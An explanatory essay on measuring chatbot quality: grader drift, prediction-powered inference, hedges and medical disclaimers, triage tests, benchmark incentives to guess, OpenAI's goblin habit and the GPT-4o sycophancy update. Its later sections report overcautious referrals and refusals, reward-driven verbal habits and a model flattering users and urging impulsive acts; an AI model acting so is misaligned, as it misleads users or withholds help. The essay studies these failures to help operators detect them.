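The error rates in the illustration would be very low for a grader that judges which of two answers people prefer. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's choices with about 55,000 human choices between chatbot answers and found that they matched 68% of the time. People's preferences are noisy, so not all of the disagreement is due to grader error.

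High agreement doesn't rule out a large bias either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader can be right on 85% of answers and still overstate or understate a model's accuracy by 15 points, if all its mistakes are in the same direction. One possible cause is a bias toward long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen graders and found this bias strong in cheap models and absent in the leading ones.

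Model graders often give different verdicts when they grade the same item again. In a test on chatbot conversations, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even the most consistent grader gave the same verdict three times in a row in only 61% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an average of 11 repeats were needed for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 repeats.

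Repeating the grading reduces this noise but leaves the bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models mark Brazilian school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although all the models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks. Averaging repeated marks made them more stable but not more accurate.

Updates can change the verdicts far more than this noise does. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the average mark, by up to 133 points. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers of scientific papers. The share of papers they accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points, while rerunning the same version changed at most five verdicts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), an updated Mistral model gave 93%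 of proposals the same score, so its scores no longer distinguished most of them.

### Telling a changed grader from a worse chatbot

An operator can detect grader drift by keeping a fixed set of human-labelled answers and periodically having the current grader mark them again. The answers and labels stay the same, so a systematic shift in the marks must come from the grader.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this with 200 fixed answers, regrading one of them for every five new answers. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 fixed answers, and one regraded for every 20 new ones, it detected the change in 7% of runs.

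Li also gave the grader a stricter prompt, which lowered the scores of live chatbot answers and could have made it look as if the chatbot had deteriorated. The method correctly attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the chatbot had deteriorated as well, but when the method detects both changes close together, it reports only the change in the grader, so an operator still has to check the chatbot after fixing the grader.

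Detecting smaller changes requires a larger fixed set. A check with 20 essays caught four of Sunkavalli's five version changes, but catching the smallest required about 100 essays. The fall in specificity from 95% to 93% would be even harder to detect, because it adds only about four false flags among 200 right answers, which could be luck. Even if every changed verdict went in the same direction, the operator would need roughly 400 right answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at a 5% false alarm rate.

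### Prediction-powered inference

The human labels can also correct the grader's overall result directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For a chatbot, it works like this:

estimate = flagged rate among all answers − (flagged rate − human error rate in the labelled sample)

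Suppose a grader flags 12% of 20,000 answers. People check a random 400 and find 37 wrong (9.25%), while the grader flags 51 of the same 400 (12.75%). The grader therefore overstates the error rate by 3.5 points, and the corrected estimate is 12% − 3.5% = 8.5%. The 400 contained a slightly higher share of wrong answers than the full 20,000. The grader also flagged a higher share of them, so the correction removes part of this sampling error.

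The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is poor, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the same traffic. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the analyst must not use the same labels to develop the grader, because the grader's errors would then look smaller than they are.

A refinement multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight, so that a poor grader counts for less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. The table applies each method to the illustrative grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, using 20,000 grades and 400 human labels:

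| Method | 95% margin of error | Human labels needed without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±2.7 points | 400 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±2.7 points | about 410 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 points | about 550 |
| The same with the best weight (about 0.6) | ±1.9 points | about 810 |
| 200 flagged and 200 unflagged answers, weighted by their share of traffic | ±1.5 points | about 1,380 |

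With the best weight, using the grader helps about as much as doubling the number of human labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased correction can do better when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. In their experiments, graders reduced the need for human labels further only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

That limit applies to labels from a simple random sample. The design in the last row of the table does better because auditors check more of the flagged answers, which contain most of the errors. Its margin is approximate because the 200 unflagged answers would contain only about two wrong ones.

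The sensitivity and specificity formula barely improves on human labels alone in this example. Lee and colleagues found the same or worse for seven graders on human preferences between chatbots, though the formula helped on an easier benchmark. The formula's advantage is that old labels remain useful when the chatbot's error rate changes. If the true rate doubled to 16.5%, an operator who still subtracted the old difference between grader and humans would get 15.2%, while the formula would give 16.5%. Prediction-powered inference makes sense when new labels arrive regularly, and the formula makes sense between batches of labels, as long as the fixed set shows no change in the grader.

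### Observation error in weather forecasting

Weather services also work with imperfect outcome data. Rain gauges record too little because wind carries rain and snow past them, and they can miss a shower a kilometre away. Radar covers the gaps between gauges, but it infers rainfall from echoes and can be badly wrong. Services therefore adjust radar estimates to fit the gauges where they have both. Prediction-powered inference similarly uses a few trusted human labels to correct estimates based on many model-generated labels.

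Before switching to a new version of a grader, an operator can have the old and new versions mark the same answers, so that a change in the grader isn't mistaken for a change in the system being graded. Running old and new instruments side by side for a while is also good practice when measuring climate. The comparison requires access to the old version, which isn't guaranteed. One of Sunkavalli's 12 graders became unavailable in the middle of the study.

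A model grader may have been trained on much of the same text as the chatbot it checks, and may mark answers correct when they contain misconceptions from that text. Repeated grading won't catch these errors, so an operator needs human labels or real outcomes to find them.

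## Hedging words, disclaimers and refusals

Chatbots usually express doubt through words such as "probably", disclaimers, advice to see a professional, or refusals to answer, rather than by stating a probability. Any one of these may be prudent, but if every answer has a caveat, users can't tell from the caveats which answers to check.

### Testing whether a hedge is informative

Suppose, for illustration, that two chatbots each give 1,000 answers and hedge on half of them. Someone then checks all the answers:

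| | Right when hedged | Right when not hedged | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 80% |
| Chatbot B | 325 of 500 (65%) | 475 of 500 (95%) | 80% |

Chatbot A's hedges have no resolution. A user who checks only its 500 hedged answers will catch 100 of its 200 mistakes, the same number expected from checking 500 answers at random. Checking chatbot B's 500 hedged answers will catch 175 of its 200 mistakes. If users read B's hedged answers as "65% sure" and its unhedged answers as "95% sure", B's skill score is 14%, compared with zero for A.

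About 27 checked answers of each kind are enough to detect a gap as large as B's with 80% power at a 5% false alarm rate. With 500 of each, the operator can reliably detect a gap of about seven points.

Resolution also depends on how often the chatbot hedges. If B hedged on 97% of its answers and the 30-point gap stayed the same, its resolution would fall to about a ninth of what it was, because only 3% of its answers would have no hedge.

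The comparison can mislead if the chatbot hedges according to subject. A chatbot that hedges on every medical answer (65% right) and on no spelling answer (95% right) produces the same figures as B, yet a user with a medical question gets a hedge whether or not the answer is right. Pooling rain forecasts from a desert and a tropical town causes the same error. The remedy is to compare hedged and unhedged answers within each subject. The grader should also judge each answer with the hedge removed, because a grader that marks hedged answers down could create the gap by itself.

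### The decline of medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models of different ages add a medical disclaimer. The study used 500 questions that people type into search engines, 100 on each of five topics: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. It also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Each model received every item three times.

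They counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or can't replace one. Advice to see a doctor did not count. For the written questions, the average rates were:

| Year of the model's release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The researchers tested all the models between late February and mid-April 2025, so the table compares model versions rather than what users saw each year. A line fitted to the four averages falls by 8.1 percentage points a year (p = 0.028), but the first average comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 average also depends heavily on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. Assuming the 2024 average weights its nine models equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3%.

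For images, the reported average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Those results alone would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't link the decline to particular design changes, and that standard prompts sent through an API may not reflect real conversations. They regard the decline as a safety concern and recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. A uniform disclaimer would not help users tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. It could still serve as a general notice about the product, but so could a line at the top of the page.

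Some disclaimers from older models varied with the case. GPT-4 Turbo added one for 34% of mammograms overall and 52% of those in the most suspicious category. Others depended mostly on the subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its mental health answers, 13.7% of its emergency answers and 0.3% of its answers on medication safety. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern in newer models' answers to questions about back pain. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet attached a disclaimer to every answer to a written question and to none of their answers about images.

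Testing whether disclaimers mark riskier answers requires judging the answers too. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, did this for ten descriptions of eye problems, giving each one to both models five times. They found almost no correlation between disclaimers and potentially harmful answers for DeepSeek R1, and a weak negative correlation for ChatGPT-4o. In the three cases where ChatGPT-4o never added a disclaimer, 11 of its 15 answers were potentially harmful, compared with 14 of 35 in the other seven. These results don't support treating a disclaimer as a danger sign, though ten cases are too few to establish that a missing disclaimer is one.

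### Referrals for almost everyone

Sharma and colleagues found that Grok 3 added no disclaimers to its answers. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis and colleagues, 2026) found that 89% of Grok 3's answers explicitly told the user to see a professional. The two studies used different questions, but their results differ mainly because Reis and colleagues counted referrals as well as disclaimers.

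Reis and colleagues used 227 questions that patients sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. A physician and a psychologist rated 34% of them as low urgency, meaning online advice would be enough at first. Four models answered every question in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional, in some cases only if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The published counts imply that at least 57% of the answers to low-urgency questions contained an unconditional referral. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed only moderately with doctors on some of them.

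The wording of the referrals was more informative than their presence. Of the 213 answers that urged the user to seek help immediately, 15 (7%) were replies to low-urgency questions. The number would have been about 72 if the models had ignored urgency. An operator who records only whether an answer contains a referral would miss this difference.

### Too much caution and too little

A system can be too cautious in mild cases and not cautious enough in serious ones. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. For each one, the service chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department. It recommended too much care in 64.8%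 of answers when home monitoring was enough, and too little in 51.6% when the patient needed an emergency department. These errors resemble forecasts that lean towards the middle. Making every recommendation more cautious would reduce the errors in emergencies but add to those in mild cases.

The emergency figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, all 128 answers were correct. One peer reviewer of Ramaswamy and colleagues' study objected that the variations in each case barely affected the recommendations, so the 960 answers were not 960 separate tests. According to Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. The prompt did require a single letter as the recommendation and ruled out clarifying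 questions. In a partial replication with five other models, natural patient messages raised accuracy on the asthma case from 48% to 80%.

ChatGPT Health is also supposed to direct users at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. In the study, these alerts were nearly unrelated to one sign of risk, whether the user had identified a method. An alert appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) when the user had identified one and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the user had not. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", a stronger conclusion than these counts support. In one scenario, the alert appeared in all 16 answers, but adding laboratory results removed it from all 16.

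Refusals make such comparisons harder. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a service for physicians. OpenEvidence recommended too little care in only 12.5% of its answers to emergency cases, but too much in 68% of its answers to cases where home monitoring was enough. It declined to choose a level of care 65 times, always in less urgent cases that described symptoms without test results.

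Among the clear cases where OpenEvidence made a recommendation, it was right 71.3% of the time, against 66.2% for ChatGPT Health. But this excludes 31 refusals. If they count as failures, OpenEvidence's accuracy is 66.7%, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's. Declining can be sensible when facts are missing, so neither accuracy figure for OpenEvidence is enough without the refusal rate.

An operator can test safety refusals in the same way as hedges, by comparing requests that the system should refuse with requests that it should answer. Most refusals can be mistakes even if the system rarely refuses harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, about 96% of its refusals are mistakes.

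### Words with fixed probabilities

A hedge such as "probably" can't be right or wrong until someone decides what probability it stands for. The National Weather Service's forecast definitions, for example, set "slight chance" at a 20% probability of rain, "chance" at 30–50% and "likely" at 60–70%. From 80% upwards, forecasters drop these words and forecast rain. Another National Weather Service list differs slightly, giving "slight chance" as 10–20%.

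With these definitions, an analyst can collect every forecast of "likely" rain and check whether it rained 60–70% of the time. When the Weather Service forecast "likely" rain for the next day between 2008 and 2010, it rained slightly more often than that.

Readers may not share the official meaning of hedging words. In a 2006 report, the National Academies noted that users interpret terms such as "chance" and "likely" as a wide range of probabilities. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent of the CIA recalled asking colleagues what odds they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Printing the intended probability next to the word avoids most of this confusion.

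A chatbot's operator can define hedging words in the model's instructions, or work out from past answers how often the answers containing each one were right. Suppose people check 300 answers containing "probably" and 300 containing "I think", and find 72% and 70% right. The margin of error on each figure is about five points, so there is no evidence that the two phrases mean different things. The operator could replace both with "answers like this are right about 70% of the time".

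### Hedges and the model's own uncertainty

Another line of research compares hedges with the model's internal uncertainty instead of with whether the answer is correct. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared how decisively a model worded an answer with how consistently it gave that answer across repeated runs. If a model names one city in 12 of 20 runs and a different one in the other eight, stating either city without a hedge is too decisive. They penalised unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones, and found that the models of the time expressed their uncertainty poorly.

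This check needs no answer key, so an operator can run it on live questions. But like other measures based on repeated runs, it can't detect a misconception that the model states without hedging every time.

Models have some usable information about their own uncertainty, as the earlier results on token probabilities and internal activations showed. Part of the reason they don't express it may be how developers train and grade them.

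### Why exams reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests reward guessing over expressing uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, and guessing gives the higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

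Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The table shows the expected score for answering, while "I don't know" always scores zero:

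| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty of 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty of 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −2.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose chatbot B answers all 1,000 of its questions, while an otherwise identical model says "I don't know" to the 500 on which B hedged. On a right-or-wrong test, B gets 800 points and the other model gets 475. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, B gets 800 − 600 = 200, and the other model gets 475 − 75 = 400.

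Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, use right-or-wrong scores as the main measure and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth allows partial credit. They argue that adding a few specialised tests for invented facts won't help while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They propose adding explicit confidence thresholds to the existing benchmarks and comparing each model's accuracy and error rates at several thresholds.

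The mathematics is sound, but it describes what an ideal test-taker would do. How well it explains real models' behavior depends on how strongly developers train or select them for these scores, which the paper doesn't measure. Humanity's Last Exam already publishes calibration errors alongside accuracy, yet many models on its list are still badly overconfident.

Exams are only one source of the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers train reward models on these preferences, then train chatbots to score well on the reward models. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats this kind of training as a separate explanation from exam scores. If that is right, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the pressure to sound certain.

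How well a penalty works also depends on how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right. At a threshold of 75%, a model that puts that chance at 70% will abstain. If the true chance is 90%, abstaining lowers its expected score by 0.6 points, and the user loses an answer that was probably right. Penalties could therefore make an underconfident model refuse needlessly.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between right, wrong and "I don't know" is too coarse. A slightly wrong date and a dangerous drug dose count as equal errors, and there is no category for a tentative answer that the user could check. Chatbot B would withhold 325 right answers by saying "I don't know", whereas a reliable hedge would let the user decide whether to look further.

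### The right amount of caution

The methods used to verify weather forecasts also work well for hedging words, once those words have fixed meanings. They can show whether claims marked "probably" are true about 70% of the time, and whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. How cautious a system should be also depends on how much harm its errors do, so these methods can't settle that question.

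Suppose a visit to a doctor costs a user $50 in time and money, and a missed illness that a doctor would have caught costs $5,000. A referral is worthwhile whenever the chance of such an illness exceeds 1%. If every user is above that threshold, sending all of them to a doctor is the right policy, even though the referrals have no resolution, meaning they don't distinguish users who are ill from users who aren't. If a visit costs $500, the threshold rises to 10%, and the same policy may send many people to a doctor whose risk is too low to justify the visit.

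The effect of a caution also depends on whether users act on it. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers seemed to have little effect on users and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. Users who have learned to ignore referrals avoid the cost of a visit but get no protection from the referral.

How likely an illness must be before it is worth seeing a doctor differs from user to user. A general "see a doctor" applies one threshold to everyone, while a calibrated probability lets each user choose their own.

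## ChatGPT's goblins and GPT-4o's flattery

An operator who counts disclaimers or referrals already suspects that something might be wrong with them. But in late 2025, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins repeatedly, which nobody had planned to count.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A single "little goblin" in an answer did no harm and could even be charming. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

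The discovery depended on luck. If, for example, "goblin" used to appear in 1 of every 10,000 answers, a 175% rise would bring that to 2.75, and someone who read 100 answers would have less than a 3% chance of seeing it. In a large company somebody will still see several, but that person also has to find them odd and say so.

### The Nerdy personality

When goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI broke the traffic down by personality, a setting that lets users choose the chatbot's tone. The "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to use playful language, accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest of the traffic (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

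Once someone has chosen which word to check, it takes very little data to find a concentration like this. If mentions of goblins were spread evenly across responses, the chance that at least two of the first three came from Nerdy responses would be about 0.2%.

The concentration doesn't show what caused it, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI's next check avoided this problem by comparing training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored responses with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

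An unbiased reward would favour the creatures in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but it takes at least 21 to produce 76.2%, and an unbiased reward would favour the creatures in 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time.

The company gave this reward only for responses written under the Nerdy instructions. During training, however, mentions of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a playful style was rewarded, some of the rewarded responses mentioned goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins more often. Developers reused some of the model's responses as examples for further training, which reinforced the pattern.

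Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced this kind of spread in two small open models. They trained each model to say "Goblin" under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and counted how often it used the word under other prompts. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some more unusual prompts did not. In 120 trained models covering four habits, a habit tended to spread further if the model's internal state under the training prompt resembled its state with no prompt.

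Earlier training also mattered. When a model learned the goblin habit under one system prompt, its goblin rate under that prompt was 63.5 percentage points higher than its average rate under the others. The gap was only 4.8 points when the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. Zhao and colleagues used examples that always contained the word, a much stronger push than OpenAI's reward, so their figures can't be used to estimate how far ChatGPT's habit should have spread. They do suggest that an operator who changes one personality should check the others.

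OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. Its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found that the model also overused the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate. As a stopgap, the company instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about creatures.

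Users were also the first to notice a later change. In August 2026, Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) reported complaints that ChatGPT had begun to swear in ordinary conversations. The swearing coincided with an update to GPT-5.6 Luna for free users, but OpenAI had not confirmed a cause.

### What a blind search would need

Small tests easily miss such habits. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested five GPT models on several prompts, ten times each. GPT-5.5 did not mention goblins in any of its ten answers when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Ten answers without a goblin are compatible with any rate up to about 26%. The author took the results as evidence against feedback training as the cause, but OpenAI's account traces the habit to a training reward. The website Arena, which could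 count words in far more traffic, published a plot of how often each GPT model used creature words.

The number of answers needed follows from a formula like the earlier one for a single stated probability, except that both periods are now samples. For a rare word that goes from a share p₁ of answers to a share p₂, a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

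answers from each period. With the assumed rise from 1 to 2.75 in 10,000, n is about 96,000. The word would then appear in about 10 answers from the first period and 26 from the second.

This calculation assumes that somebody has already chosen the word. A blind search has to watch the whole vocabulary, and with 50,000 words a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 2,500 false alarms in every comparison. To keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5%, the operator has to test each word at a level of one in a million. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 4.89:

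| Rise from 1 in 10,000 | Answers per period, one word | Answers per period, 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 175% ("goblin") | 96,000 | 400,000 |
| 52% ("gremlin") | 730,000 | 3.1 million |

Monitoring 50,000 times as many words requires only about four times as many answers to detect a rise in one word's use. The size of the rise and the word's frequency matter more. A word that is ten times as common requires about a tenth as many answers.

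OpenAI had more than enough data for this. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, so 400,000 answers would have been fewer than one for every thousand weekly users.

However, answers from the same conversation are not independent. One commenter on the LessWrong post recalled a conversation in which goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn. If each conversation has ten answers and the correlation within a conversation is 0.3, the number of answers needed rises from 400,000 to about 1.5 million. Taking only one answer from each conversation avoids the problem.

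Searching within slices of the traffic makes the threshold stricter, but it can still reduce the data needed if the word is much more common in one slice. Suppose the operator also splits the traffic by ten personalities, for 500,000 tests in all. If "goblin" had been as concentrated in Nerdy responses at the GPT-5.1 launch as it was later, about 17,000 Nerdy answers from each period would have been enough.

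The correction for multiple tests accounts only for chance. "Goblin" probably becomes more common around Halloween, and a news event can make any name more common overnight, even if the model hasn't changed. Comparing the old and new versions on the same days removes most of these effects.

Operators can also do this before release, by replaying old conversations with the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company took real conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the final answer, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI used this to estimate rates of disallowed content and deception, but an operator could also count words in the same answers. The company warns that the estimates are sometimes significantly biased, because replaying conversations with the old model doesn't reproduce the rates in its real traffic. An operator should therefore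 replay the conversations with both models and compare the two replays.

### Excess vocabulary in scientific abstracts

Outsiders can't see a chatbot's logs, but they can look for its habits in published text. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched 15.1 million PubMed abstracts without deciding in advance which words to look for. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths in the COVID pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

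For each of 26,657 words, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to get an expected frequency for 2024. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it. They then calculated two figures:

- the gap, which is the actual frequency minus the expected one and shows shifts in common words. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected.
- the ratio of the two frequencies, which shows shifts in rare words. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected.

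With over a million abstracts a year, a significance test would flag far too many words. If a word appears in 10% of abstracts, a change of just 0.2 percentage points from one year to the next is nearly five standard errors, and ordinary changes in fashion could easily be that large. Kobak and colleagues instead set thresholds for the size of the change, well above the values for most pre-pandemic words. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap of more than one percentage point. An operator could set thresholds for a chatbot the same way, by measuring how much its vocabulary varies from one period to the next when there has been no update.

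In 2024, 454 words exceeded the limits, compared with at most 190 in any year of the pandemic. Almost all of the pandemic words related to subject matter, such as "remdesivir", while 379 of the 2024 words related to style. This distinction would help a chatbot's operator, who can expect topics to change but has less reason to expect a sudden change in style.

Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the estimate. If a word should appear in a share p of papers and actually appears in a share q, then

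share of papers written with a language model ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For example, "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so language models affected at least 17/67 of those, or 25%. Using sets of marker words instead of one, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of full papers from that month showed signs of help from language models. That estimate assumes that nearly every assisted paper contains at least one marker word. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share.

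The expected frequency is the weak point, because nobody can observe how scientists would have written in 2025 without chatbots. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that words such as "delve" also became more common in unscripted podcast conversations after ChatGPT's release (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*). Some of the rise in abstracts may therefore come from people who have picked up the words themselves. Other writers avoid these words because they have become known as signs of chatbot use, and Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger.

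The alternative is to prompt a model for sample texts and estimate what mixture of human and machine writing would produce the observed word frequencies. But Holzwarth and colleagues note that the result depends on the models and prompts, which is why two such studies estimated language model use in the same computer science abstracts at 35% and 18%.

A chatbot's operator has an easier task than these researchers because the operator knows which model wrote each answer. Users can still distort the count by bringing up goblins themselves, as many presumably did once the joke had spread, so the operator should exclude answers to users who used the word first. It also makes sense to count answers containing the word rather than its total uses, so that an answer that repeats it counts only once. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) counts texts this way, using short excerpts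 from 100,000 model texts per language, close to the 96,000 in the goblin example.

Measuring excess vocabulary in published text would probably not have exposed the goblins. Scientists would delete any mention of a goblin from an abstract, and the method can't distinguish one company's model from another's.

### The GPT-4o update

In the goblin case, OpenAI had the evidence in its logs, but nobody was counting. About seven months before the GPT-5.1 launch, the company released an update to GPT-4o that it had measured extensively, with favourable results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened.

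The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A supportive reply to someone thinking of leaving a job can be sensible, but if a chatbot supports nearly every plan, users learn little from its support about whether a plan is good.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

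The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suggests that the new reward was too easy to satisfy, since reinforcement learning tends to optimize whichever reward is simplest. Lambert is interpreting OpenAI's account from outside the company, but his explanation fits the facts.

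Before release, OpenAI had run its usual checks. Its offline tests, which use prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of everyone else, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the offline and A/B results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

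### Why more users would not have helped

Users' approval was part of the fault, so a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose that 10% of conversations are about the user's own plans or behavior. In these, the old version earns approval 50% of the time and a flattering new version 70%. In all other conversations, both earn 70%. Overall approval rises from 68% to 70%:

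| Rated conversations per version | Rise in approval | In standard errors | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 points | 1.0 | could be luck |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 3.1 | new version better |
| 100,000 | 2 points | 9.7 | new version better, almost certainly |

Now suppose an independent reader would have found 80% of the old version's answers about plans and behavior sound, but only 60% of the new version's. The overall share of sound answers then falls by two points, as much as approval rises. Breaking approval down by type of conversation would mislead the operator further, since approval would rise by 20 points in the conversations where the share of sound answers fell most.

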